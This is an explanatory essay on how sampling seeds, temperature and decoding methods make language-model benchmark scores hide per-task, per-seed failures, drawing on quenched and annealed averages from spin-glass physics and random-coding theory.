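# Per-Seed Cliffs and Averaged Smoothness in AI Reliability Evaluation

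## Where chance enters a language model's answers and its test scores

A language model is a program that continues a text. It answers a question one small piece at a time, usually with a random choice at each piece. Two attempts at the same question can therefore differ, and on a hard question one may be right and the other wrong. Reliability evaluation tries to measure how often that happens, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The result is usually a single number, the share of right answers.

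That number is an average over the tasks and the random choices. Such averages tend to change smoothly when a developer rewords a prompt or makes the tasks longer. But if the operator of a system in daily use fixed the random choices once and kept them, each task either works every time or fails every time. A task that fails in 10% of test runs could then fail every time for one customer and never for the next nine. A small change to the input can also flip the outcome. Such a jump is called a per-seed cliff, after the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

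### From probabilities to text

Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that in English range from one character to one word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which comes to six tokens. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and for any text so far it computes a score for each of them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the standard way to turn the scores into probabilities. If token v has score z_v, its probability is

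$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a positive number. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At T = 0.5 the favourite climbs to 0.867, and at T = 2 it drops to 0.506. Low temperature sharpens the model's preferences and high temperature flattens them.

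The program picks each token at random, according to the tokens' probabilities. Aboulalaâ describes this as throwing a dart blindly at a segment of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths equal the probabilities. The computer uses a random number between 0 and 1 as the dart. In the toy example at T = 1, the cuts fall at 0.665 and 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 picks the second token. The program adds that token to the text, recomputes every probability, and draws again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, and each token shifts the probabilities of everything after it.

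Most systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, keeping either the k most probable tokens (top-k) or the smallest set that covers, say, 95% of the probability (top-p). Aboulalaâ uses arithmetic to explain why. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and one is enough to send the rest of the text off course.

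A random number generator computes the whole list of darts from a starting number, the sampling seed, so the same seed always yields the same list. The cuts, however, depend on the model and the prompt. If a slight rewording of the prompt moves the first cut in the toy example from 0.665 to 0.71, the dart at 0.70 now picks the first token, and the rest of the answer can change too, even though the seed is the same and the probabilities moved by less than five points. The same seed can also produce different texts in different software. Aboulalaâ describes a second method, common on graphics processors, that adds separate random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. It gives exactly the same probabilities as the dart method, but a program that uses it will generally produce a different text from the same seed.

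Greedy decoding uses no randomness. It always picks the most probable next token, and it is also called temperature 0 because that token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature T shrinks towards zero. The greedy answer usually isn't typical of the model's sampled answers. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step, a sampled text will match the greedy one for ten tokens about once in 2,900 tries. Greedy decoding also doesn't reliably find the most probable text as a whole, since the most probable next token can lead to improbable continuations.

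### What varies, and what a deployed system holds still

A system's configuration is everything that stays the same from one use to the next: the weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), the prompt template, the decoding rule, any fixed seed, the software and the hardware. Randomness is frozen if someone makes the random choice once and keeps it for every use, and redrawn if the system makes the choice again at each use. Some sources of variation are frozen, some are redrawn, and some can be either.

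The sampling seed is the easiest seed for an operator to fix or change. It often has little effect on the score for a whole benchmark. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the untrained base model scored 32.5, 33.5 and 34.0 under three sampling seeds on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. But each score averages 32 answers per question, so their close agreement doesn't show how the model would perform on a single question under a single seed.

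Training also has a seed, which sets the model's random initial weights and the order of its training data. All users of a deployed model get the weights from one training run, and so from one seed, until the developer ships another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning runs (extra training of an existing model) that differed only in their seed. Decoding was greedy and the benchmark was fixed, so any spread in scores had to come from training. That spread was roughly twice the ±3.4 percentage points that the choice of 1,000 test questions would imply.

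The wording of a request combines an operator's fixed template with whatever users type around it. If a user sends the same form letter every morning, that text is fixed too.

Numerical noise comes from the hardware and the serving software. The result of a calculation can depend slightly on which other requests the machine is handling at the same time. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, has a mode to remove this dependence, described in its *Batch invariance* documentation. Without such a mode, the noise varies from call to call with the machine's traffic, even at temperature 0.

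The last source of chance is the environment in which an agent acts. An agent is a model that browses, runs code or operates other software. Search results change and servers time out, so a deployed agent can face different conditions on each run. A benchmark that runs every attempt in an identical saved copy of a website holds those conditions fixed, which is the opposite of the error a test can make with the seed.

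### A grid of tasks and seeds

Write Y(x, s) = 1 if task x succeeds with randomness s, and Y(x, s) = 0 if it fails. Unless something else is under discussion, s is the sampling seed and the rest of the configuration stays put. The success probability of a task, p(x), is the average of Y(x, s) over s. The benchmark score is the average of p(x) over the N tasks:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i), \qquad p(x) = \mathrm{E}_s[Y(x,s)]$$

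Evaluators can't observe p(x) directly, so they estimate it by running a task many times and counting the outcomes. Often they skip the repeated runs. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026) point out in *Beyond the Singular* that benchmark evaluations commonly rely on deterministic decoding or one random answer per question.

Here is a made-up system with five tasks and five seeds.

| Task | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | p(x) |
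|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each seed fails exactly one task, so every column averages 0.8. The failed task can differ between seeds. Seed 5 always fails task B, for example, and seed 1 always fails task C. An engineer who reran the benchmark with a new seed to check for flukes would find nothing, because the column average doesn't show which task failed.

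Averaging by row restores the differences between tasks and shows that D is the weakest, but it hides which failures occur under the same seed. If the single failures of B, C and E all moved to seed 5, and D failed under seeds 4 and 5, then seed 5 would score 0.2, seed 4 would score 0.8 and the other three would score 1.0. Each p(x) and the overall score of 0.8 would stay the same, but a customer stuck with seed 5 would have a nearly useless product.

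The overall average loses the most. Suppose tasks A to D succeed under every seed and E fails under every seed. The score is again 0.8, and so is every column average, but there is no luck left in the system at all. It simply cannot do E. Changing the seed would rescue task B in the table and would never rescue E here. Anyone with the overall score alone cannot tell these situations apart. (The same goes for anyone trying to work out pass@k and pass^k, the chances that at least one of k attempts succeeds or that all k do, which need p(x) task by task.)

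Statistics offers a partial repair. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance of the marks in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,s}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)] + \mathrm{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]$$

The first term on the right side measures how much tasks differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the outcome varies on a given task. (Wang's notation covers any kind of mark; this version is for marks of 0 and 1.) With marks of 0 and 1, the score alone determines the total variance, so a score of 0.8 always gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the table, 0.016 of this comes from difficulty and 0.144 from variation within tasks, so nine tenths of the variance is due to chance. In the version where E always fails, difficulty accounts for all 0.16. The formula uses only the row averages, so it gives the same result for the table and for the version with the disastrous seed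 5. Distinguishing those two requires the full grid.

Wang found that on real benchmarks, the variation within questions typically exceeds the variation between questions. But that result concerns the difference between two models on the same questions, where shared difficulty largely cancels out, so it does not settle how the variation in one model's own grid divides.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses a real grid of results, with each question marked right or wrong for eight training seeds of a small model, PolyPythia-410M, at ten stages of training. It also includes a warning that low variance does not always mean a model is reliable. If a model has probability p of getting a task right, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. A model guessing on a four-option test, with p near 0.25, will therefore vary less than it would on a test where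 p is near 0.5.

### Three kinds of deployment

With fresh randomness, the system redraws s at each call. The large commercial models now normally work this way, and customers have little control over it. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Google tells developers that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the same settings and that future models will return an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists a seed setting, but marks it as deprecated and promises only a "best effort" at repeatable answers.

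Fixed seeds are still used mainly where people run open models on their own machines. *Deterministic Inference*, a manual page for the serving program SGLang, shows how to attach a sampling seed to each request so that the same request with the same seed always returns the same response. In vLLM, another serving program, the seed defaults to 0. That default sets the random number generator's state when the program starts, which fixes the sequence of draws for the whole run. A given request should therefore get the same draws only if it arrives at the same point in the same traffic.

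Reusing a model's saved output also freezes a random draw, whatever the seed setting. If a company asks a model once for a billing script and then runs the script every night, the model's random choices were made on the day it wrote the script. Using fresh randomness for each call to the model doesn't help customers whom that script bills incorrectly.

Greedy decoding is the remaining kind. It is also common with open models, and Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library applies it by default. Like a fixed seed, it gives one answer per prompt, apart from numerical noise, but it can differ in its effect on the average score. Wang notes that fixing the seed leaves the expected score unchanged, whereas lowering the temperature can shift it. Greedy decoding amounts to an extra column in the grid, one that no seed produced and that the other columns do not reliably predict.

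*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores that the same models, now old, get with greedy decoding and with repeated sampling. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 83.5 with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0 over 128 sampled runs at temperature 1. The best and worst sampled runs were 11.3 points apart, so even the best scored below the greedy run. Sampling can also give the higher score, as it did on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 47.8 with greedy decoding and averaged 50.7 with sampling.

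In one question from the same experiment, Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not enrol him again if the cost works out at more than $10 per class attended. The problem is to find how many classes he can miss. He has to attend six, so the answer is four. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got this wrong in 89% of 128 samples, which puts p(x) at about 0.11. Greedy decoding gave the right answer, but its reasoning was nonsense. It subtracted a price of $6 from a limit of $10 and called the result four classes, which still counted as correct because only the final number is marked. On this question, a user would see the model succeed every time with greedy decoding but fail about nine times in ten with sampling.

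Which average, if any, describes a user's experience depends on whether the system uses fresh randomness or a fixed seed, and on whether the user brings many kinds of task or repeats one. With fresh randomness, a user with a wide mix of tasks will see something close to the benchmark score if the mix resembles the benchmark. A user who repeats one task will instead see p(x) for that task, which may be far from the benchmark score. With a fixed seed, a wide mix of tasks gives a column average, while one repeated task gives a single cell of the grid, so the user gets the same 0 or 1 every time and never an average such as 0.8.

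## Quenched and annealed averages

Physicists who study disordered materials have long faced the same problem as a customer who has only one seed. Each piece of such a material has its own fixed, random irregularities. A theory can predict averages over all the pieces that might have formed, but an experimenter has only one of them. Physicists therefore distinguish quenched from annealed averages, and ask separately whether an average applies to a single piece.

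### Two orders of averaging

The standard example is a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms act like tiny magnets, or spins, that point up or down. Some pairs of spins have less energy when they point the same way, others when they point opposite ways, and the strengths of these couplings are random. The spins flip constantly, but the couplings, written J, are fixed when the sample forms, so J is frozen randomness.

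Let H(σ; J) be the energy of an arrangement σ of the spins in a sample with couplings J. The partition function adds up a weight for every possible arrangement:

$$Z(J) = \sum_{\sigma} e^{-\beta H(\sigma;\,J)}$$

where β is one divided by the temperature. (The denominator in the formula for token probabilities is a sum of the same kind, with a token's score in place of minus the energy.) Physicists mostly need the logarithm of Z, because it gives the free energy, from which they derive a material's other thermal properties. They can average it over samples in two ways:

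$$\text{quenched} = \mathrm{E}_J[\log Z(J)], \qquad \text{annealed} = \log \mathrm{E}_J[Z(J)]$$

The quenched average takes the logarithm for each sample and then averages the results. The annealed average pools the samples first and then takes the logarithm. Castellani and Cavagna explain in *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* that pooling treats the couplings as if they fluctuated together with the spins. This is normally wrong for a spin glass at low temperature, but it makes the calculation much easier.

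The terms "quenched" and "annealed" come from metallurgy. According to *Critical properties of disordered XY model on sparse random graphs* (2017), annealing means cooling a sample slowly enough for the disorder to rearrange along with the spins, while quenching means cooling it so fast that the disorder stays fixed. *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) chooses between the two averages by comparing the length of the experiment with the time the disorder takes to relax. The annealed average applies if the experiment is much longer than the relaxation time, and the quenched average applies if the disorder takes longer than the experiment to relax. By this test, a sampling seed that changes at every call belongs with annealed disorder, and the weights of a deployed model belong with quenched disorder.

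One can take an annealed average at a single temperature. It shares only a metaphor with simulated annealing, an optimisation method that gradually lowers a temperature so that a random search settles on a good solution. Lowering a language model's temperature towards greedy decoding is also unrelated to annealed averaging. Usage varies even within physics. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) warns that "quenched" and "annealed" can mean quite different things in different contexts, and adds a "doubly-annealed" average of its own.

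### Why the annealed average is never smaller

The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so it never rises above any of its tangents. Write m for E[Z]. The tangent at m gives, for every positive Z,

$$\log Z \le \log m + \frac{Z-m}{m}$$

Averaging both sides over J makes the last term zero, because the average of Z is m. This leaves E[log Z] ≤ log E[Z], which is Jensen's inequality for the logarithm. The two sides are equal only if Z is the same for every sample, and the difference between them is the Jensen gap. For example, if two equally likely samples have Z = 1 and Z = 100, then in base-10 logarithms the quenched average is 1 and the annealed average is log 50.5, or about 1.7.

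In large systems the gap can be very large, because Z grows exponentially with the number of spins. Merhav (2010), in *Information Theory and Statistical Physics*, works through a toy case, Bernard Derrida's random energy model. It has n spins and so 2^n arrangements, each with an energy drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance n/2. At high temperature the two averages agree, and both give log Z per spin as ln 2 + β²/4. Once β passes 2√(ln 2), about 1.67, the quenched value becomes β√(ln 2), while the annealed value is still ln 2 + β²/4.

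At half the critical temperature, these formulas give a Z near 16^n for a typical sample and an average Z near 32^n. The average is higher because about one sample in 8^n contains an arrangement of exceptionally low energy, which raises its Z to about 256^n. These rare samples determine the annealed average, since 256^n divided by 8^n is 32^n. With 100 spins, an experimenter would need to make about 10^90 samples to expect one of them.

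### A hundred configurations

Failure rates can behave in the same way. Suppose a developer could ship any of 100 configurations of a system, which differ, say, in their training seed. Of these, 99 fail once in a million uses and one fails once in ten. The arithmetic mean of the failure rates is

$$\frac{99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1}{100} \approx 0.001$$

or about 1 in 1,000. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and then undoes the logarithm, is

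$$10^{\,(99\times(-6)\,+\,(-1))/100} = 10^{-5.95} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 1.1 in a million. The logarithm of the arithmetic mean is the annealed average, the logarithm of the geometric mean is the quenched one, and the two means differ by a factor of about 890.

If the developer ships all 100 configurations and spreads a million uses evenly over them, it should expect about 1,001 failures, 1,000 of them from the one bad configuration. The arithmetic mean gives this expected total exactly, but it doesn't describe the reliability any single customer gets. If each of 100 customers receives a different configuration, 99 of them have a system a thousand times more reliable than the mean, and the other has one a hundred times less reliable.

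The geometric mean is 12% too high for the 99 lucky customers, but it is too low by a factor of about 89,000 for the unlucky one. It also barely changes if the bad configuration gets worse. If that configuration failed on every use, the geometric mean would rise from 1.12 to 1.15 in a million, while the arithmetic mean would rise tenfold, to 1 in 100.

The two means belong to one family. Raise each failure rate P to a power s, average, and undo the power:

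$$M_s = \left(\mathrm{E}[P^s]\right)^{1/s}$$

For the 100 configurations this gives:

| Power s | Mean failure rate |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 (geometric mean) | 1.1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 17 in a million |
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| growing without limit (worst case) | 1 in 10 |

Physicists use the low end of this family to calculate quenched averages. They work out the average of Z^s for whole numbers s, which is comparatively easy, and then treat s as if it could shrink to zero. This is called the replica trick, and its last step is not guaranteed to work, as Castellani and Cavagna jokingly acknowledge. For the developer, no single value of s gives an adequate summary, because there are two kinds of configuration. An accurate description has to give the failure rate and share of each kind.

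### Random error-correcting codes

Communication engineers met this problem in a setting much closer to reliability testing. To send messages over a noisy channel, a sender assigns each possible message its own codeword, a string of n symbols, and the receiver works out from the garbled string which codeword was most likely sent. The full list of codewords is the code. Since Claude Shannon's work, theorists have studied codes made by drawing the codewords at random, because the average over all such codes is easier to analyse than any particular code. If the sender doesn't pack too much information into each symbol, the error probability falls exponentially as n grows, and the error exponent measures how fast it falls.

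There are two such exponents, depending on where the logarithm goes. With P_e(C) for the error probability of code C,

$$E_{\text{random}} = \lim_{n\to\infty} -\frac{1}{n}\ln \mathrm{E}[P_e(C)], \qquad E_{\text{typical}} = \lim_{n\to\infty} -\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{E}[\ln P_e(C)]$$

The random-coding exponent is the annealed quantity and the typical-code exponent is the quenched one. The minus signs in their definitions reverse Jensen's inequality, so the typical-code exponent is at least as large as the random-coding exponent.

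In 2002 Alexander Barg and David Forney demonstrated the difference for a channel that flips each transmitted bit with a fixed probability. At low rates, meaning little information per symbol, the typical code did strictly better than the average error probability implied. Merhav (2017), in *Error Exponents of Typical Random Codes*, extended the result to memoryless channels generally, where noise affects each symbol separately. The typical code does better because a few poor codes, rather than the channel noise, dominate the average at low rates.

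Suppose, with invented numbers, that at length 100 a typical code has an error probability of e^−50, and that one code in e^20, or about one in 500 million, is poor, with an error probability of e^−10. The poor codes add e^−20 × e^−10 = e^−30 to the average, far more than the e^−50 from all the others. An engineer who draws a code at random will almost certainly get a typical one, and quoting the average will then overstate its error probability by a factor of about 500 million. Merhav considers the typical exponent the more relevant of the two, because the engineer selects the code once and for all. He compares this with a disordered material, for which nature "selects" the random parameters just once.

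The engineer still takes a risk in relying on the typical value, and Tamir, Merhav and colleagues (2019) quantified it in *Large Deviations Behavior of the Logarithmic Error Probability of Random Codes*. The chance of drawing a code noticeably worse than typical shrinks exponentially with n, while the chance of drawing one noticeably better shrinks double-exponentially. They also plotted the typical and average error exponents for a channel that corrupts only one of its two symbols, with probability 0.001. The exponents differ at low rates and coincide above about 0.279 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), where the highest usable rate is about 0.685 nats. For this channel, then, poor codes distort the average over roughly the lower two fifths of the range. Cocco, Guillén i Fàbregas and Font-Segura (2022), in *Typical Error Exponents*, extended the guarantee to channels with memory by proving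 a lower bound on the exponent that a randomly drawn code beats with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows.

The gap isn't inevitable. Merhav (2026), in *Soft Covering via Hypothesis Testing*, studies a detector that must tell whether a string of symbols came from a random code sent through a noisy channel or from independent random draws with no code behind them. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real signal. For almost every code, the exponents of both errors converge to their annealed values, at all rates and all detection thresholds. (The paper also states that the average logarithm converges to the same value, but the printed proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, so the result about almost every code is the safer one to use.)

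Merhav attributes the agreement to the form of the detector's test, which sums one independent term for each codeword. Because there are exponentially many codewords, the relative fluctuations of the sum become negligible. In a spin glass, by contrast, all the terms of Z depend on the same couplings, so they vary together. In ordinary decoding, the error probability depends on a maximum instead of a sum, which makes it sensitive to a rare bad codeword.

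Independence alone can't explain this, however, because the terms also have to be similar enough in size that no small group dominates the total. The random energy model sums exponentially many independent terms, but it has a gap at low temperature because a few of them outweigh all the rest.

### When one sample can stand for all

A quenched average is still an average. It holds the disorder fixed while it deals with each sample, but then it averages over the disorder all the same, as the geometric mean of the 100 configurations does. Nobody can apply it to one particular sample without a further property, self-averaging. A quantity X is self-averaging if its relative variance across samples vanishes as the sample size N grows:

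$$R_X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{E}[X]^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

When this holds, a measurement on one very large sample gives a good estimate of the average over all samples, according to *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems* (Wiseman and Domany, 1995). *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) uses a closely related definition, in which the probability that a sample differs from the average by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. It adds that physicists often assume self-averaging where a rigorous proof is hard.

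The usual argument for self-averaging, which Wiseman and Domany credit to Robert Brout, starts by cutting a large sample into blocks, each so big that its neighbours hardly affect it. The sample's energy per atom is then an average of nearly independent block values, so its variance is inversely proportional to the number of blocks. The logarithm of Z also self-averages because it is roughly a sum over blocks, but Z is roughly a product over blocks and generally does not. If log Z is 1,000 give or take 10, it varies by 1%, but Z varies by a factor of about 22,000 in either direction.

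Brout's argument fails at a critical point, the temperature at which a material changes from one phase to another, because correlations then stretch across the whole sample and leave no independent blocks. Wiseman and Domany simulated disordered magnets on square grids. Away from the critical point, all the quantities they examined were self-averaging, with a variance that fell in inverse proportion to the area of the grid. At the critical point, the relative variances of the magnetisation and of the susceptibility, which measures the response to a magnetic field, did not shrink towards zero as the grids grew. *Random walks and polymers in the presence of quenched disorder* gives the same explanation for the failure, and distinguishes critical points with slow self-averaging from those with none. Even a self-averaging total may not be smooth in detail, since the magnetisation of one sample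 can rise in steps while the average over samples rises evenly.

Castellani and Cavagna mention a simpler way that an average can fail. If a quantity's distribution has two separate peaks, its average is a very poor guide to the values it takes. The mark for a language model's answer is an extreme case, since it can only be 0 or 1. For one task with success probability p, the relative variance of the mark across seeds is (1 − p)/p, and adding other tasks to the benchmark does not reduce it.

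The score for a whole benchmark has a better chance, with the questions as the blocks, but many benchmarks are small. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models under 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in the share of questions answered correctly at the first attempt. The variation was largest on two competition tests with only 30 and 40 questions. A standard deviation of 15 points is surprisingly high, because if the outcomes on 30 questions are independent, it can't exceed 9.1 points, the value when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Either the questions in a run tended to succeed and fail together, as they do under the disastrous seed 5 in the earlier example, or the largest figures are ranges rather than standard deviations.

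Averaging more answers per question reduces the spread between seeds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, which averages 32 answers per question, reports standard deviations between seeds of only 0.2 to 1.2 points.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The comparison with physics rests on several premises, and they don't all hold for a language model.

The distinction between quenched and annealed averages requires something frozen and something that keeps varying. A system with a fixed sampling seed has both. The seed plays the role of J, and the users' requests play the role of the spins. If the system draws fresh randomness at each call, its weights are still frozen, so the training seed can play the role of J.

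It also requires a known distribution for the frozen part. A physicist specifies how the couplings vary from sample to sample, and a coding theorist specifies how to draw the code. Seeds meet this requirement because an evaluator can draw as many as needed. Prompt templates and model versions don't meet it because developers choose them, usually after comparing several, and an average over "all templates" depends on whose list one uses. Greedy decoding doesn't meet it either, because it isn't a random draw.

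The premise that fails most clearly is the logarithm. Mean accuracy is linear in the marks Y(x, s), so the order of averaging makes no difference:

$$\mathrm{E}_s\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y(x_i,s)\right] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{E}_s[Y(x_i,s)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)$$

As Wang noted, fixing the seed leaves the expected score unchanged. It changes only how the failures are distributed among users. There is no Jensen gap in expected accuracy, so the fact that quenched averages are lower than annealed ones does not imply that a system with a frozen seed has lower expected accuracy.

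The quenched and annealed averages differ when the quantity of interest is nonlinear. For example, a system with a 0.9 probability of success on a task could attempt it ten times, using either a new seed for each attempt or the same seed throughout.

| Quantity | New seed each time | One seed, averaged over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All ten attempts succeed | 0.35 | 0.9 |
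| At least one of ten succeeds | 0.9999999999 | 0.9 |

When all ten attempts use the same seed, they have the same outcome, so nine seeds in ten give ten successes and one in ten gives ten failures. Freezing the seed therefore makes the system look better by the all-attempts measure and worse by the at-least-one measure.

Thresholds and extremes are nonlinear too. In the version of the five-task grid with the disastrous seed, the average of 0.8 meets a requirement of 0.75, but one customer in five has a system that scores 0.2. A guarantee to the worst-off customer depends on that minimum, which the average does not determine.

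Logarithms are natural when success probabilities multiply, as in a long answer that is right only if every step is right, and spin models of language-model errors build on this. They work poorly for ordinary scores, because a single task that always fails has a log p(x) of minus infinity, which makes the average over the whole benchmark minus infinity too.

The same thing happens in physics. *Statistical mechanical models of integer factorization problem* (2016) takes the quenched average of log W over many random instances of a problem, where W is a count of states. A single instance with W = 0 makes this average minus infinity, so for that part of the analysis the paper uses the annealed average instead. This suits its aim of describing the average case, for which a few instances with W = 0 don't matter. In a reliability test, however, the evaluator may be looking for the task that always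 fails.

Estimating success probabilities from a limited number of runs makes the problem worse. A task with a success probability of 0.01 will fail all 32 test runs about 72% of the time, and the logarithm of its estimated success probability is then minus infinity, although the true value is finite. Evaluators can replace the zeros with a small positive floor, but the result then depends on the arbitrary floor they choose. If 99 tasks always succeed and one always fails, the geometric mean of the success probabilities is 0.93 with a floor of one in a thousand and 0.87 with a floor of one in a million.

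## Sharp steps in one system under a smooth average

When a developer improves a prompt slightly, the average success rate usually rises slightly. But for a customer who runs a single task with a fixed seed, the task either succeeds every time or fails every time, so the improvement usually changes nothing. Occasionally it turns a permanent failure into a permanent success, and more rarely it does the reverse. A model that answers with one token can illustrate how these sudden changes are compatible with a gradual change in the average.

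### One token and one seed

Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, a correct one with score t and a wrong one with score 0. The score t stands for whatever someone can adjust, such as how clearly the prompt puts the question. At temperature 1 the probability of the correct token is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The seed supplies a random number u between 0 and 1, and the output is correct exactly when u is below p(t), which happens once t exceeds ln(u/(1 − u)). For u = 0.7, this threshold is 0.85. As t increases from 0.84 to 0.86, the success probability rises only from 0.698 to 0.703, but the output for this seed changes from always wrong to always correct.

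That jump is a per-seed cliff. With the seed and the rest of the configuration fixed, a small adjustment to an input or setting abruptly changes the outcome, although the success probability barely changes.

Other seeds have their steps at different values of t, such as −1.39 for u = 0.2 and 2.20 for u = 0.9. The average over seeds at a given t is the share of seeds whose step lies below t, which equals p(t). The smooth curve is therefore a running count of sharp steps. Between t = 0.8 and t = 0.9 it rises from 69.0% to 71.1% because 2.1% of seeds pass their step, while the results for the other 97.9% stay the same.

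Greedy decoding picks the correct token whenever t is above 0, so its step is at t = 0. At temperature T, the step for a given u is at T × ln(u/(1 − u)). For u = 0.7, the step is at 0.85 when T = 1 and at 0.085 when T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the steps for all seeds converge to 0. On a single task, greedy decoding therefore has a cliff that averaging over seeds does not smooth.

### The sampler decides where the steps fall

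The rule "u below p(t)" is the dart method, which statisticians call inverse transform sampling. The rule depends on the order in which the program lists the tokens. If the wrong token comes first, the program picks the correct one when u is above 1 − p(t), and the step for u = 0.7 moves from t = 0.85 to t = −0.85.

Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use the method that adds noise to each score, according to *DiFR* (2025). It is called the Gumbel-max trick. For every token v the program draws a uniform random number U_v, computes the noise

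$$G_v = -\ln(-\ln U_v)$$

and picks the token with the highest sum of score and noise. In the two-token example the correct token wins when t is greater than the wrong token's noise minus its own.

| Method | Random numbers | Step at t = |
|---|---|---|
| Dart, correct token listed first | u = 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Dart, wrong token listed first | u = 0.7 | −0.85 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.7 for the correct token, 0.4 for the wrong one | −0.94 |
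| Greedy | none | 0 |

The three random methods give the same average over seeds. This holds for Gumbel-max because −ln U behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at random. Adding t to the correct token's score makes its event occur at e^t times the rate of the other token's, so it occurs first with probability e^t/(e^t + 1), which equals p(t). *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves the result for any number of tokens.

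A company that changes its serving software can therefore change where the steps fall for every customer without changing the expected benchmark score. An evaluator who compares two models by their expected scores can't detect such changes either. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the expected difference between two models' scores is the same whether the models share their noise or draw it separately.

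The sampler also affects how many seeds a small disturbance flips. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) compares pairs of model copies that differ only in numerical details. Both copies in a pair received the same random numbers, and the paper reports how often they chose different tokens at positions where the model was less than 99% sure. In one comparison, where about 1.2% of the probability had shifted between tokens, the copies disagreed on 3.7% of these tokens with the dart method and 1.6% with Gumbel-max.

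The dart method does worse because each token's segment starts where the segments of all earlier tokens end, so tiny changes to many unlikely tokens add up and shift the boundaries between the likely ones. With Gumbel-max, a change to one token's score moves only that token's total. No way of sharing random numbers could bring the disagreement below 1.2%, the amount of probability that shifted. Even at 1.6% per token, a text with 100 uncertain positions has roughly an 80% chance of diverging somewhere, if the positions are independent.

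### From one token to a whole answer

*Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) writes the whole process in one line. If ℓ is the score of token j at position i, and ξ is the noise for that token at that position, then the chosen token is

$$y_i = \arg\max_j \left(\ell_{i,j}(y_{<i}) + \xi_{i,j}\right)$$

The scores depend on all the tokens so far, written y_{<i}. If the noise is fixed, the text is a deterministic function of the prompt. But if one token changes, the later scores change too, and the same noise can produce a completely different continuation.

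An improvement in the average can therefore break individual seeds. In an invented task, the first token commits the model to method A, which succeeds 90% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 30% of the time. An engineer rewords the prompt so that the model always starts with A instead of B, and the average success rate rises from 30% to 90%. If the later draws have unrelated effects on the two texts, 63% of seeds go from failure to success, 34% stay as they were, and 3% go from success to failure. A customer using a seed in that 3% would see a task that had always worked start to fail, even though the new prompt is much better on average.

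*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives real examples of such steps under greedy decoding. The experiment weakened Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's preference for common tokens by lowering a continuous setting from 1 to 0.65. On three school mathematics problems, the outputs at the two settings began identically and split at a single token, after which the model reached a wrong answer at 1 and the right one at 0.65. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of its count. The adjusted model wrote "invited" instead and counted the host. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such splits are.

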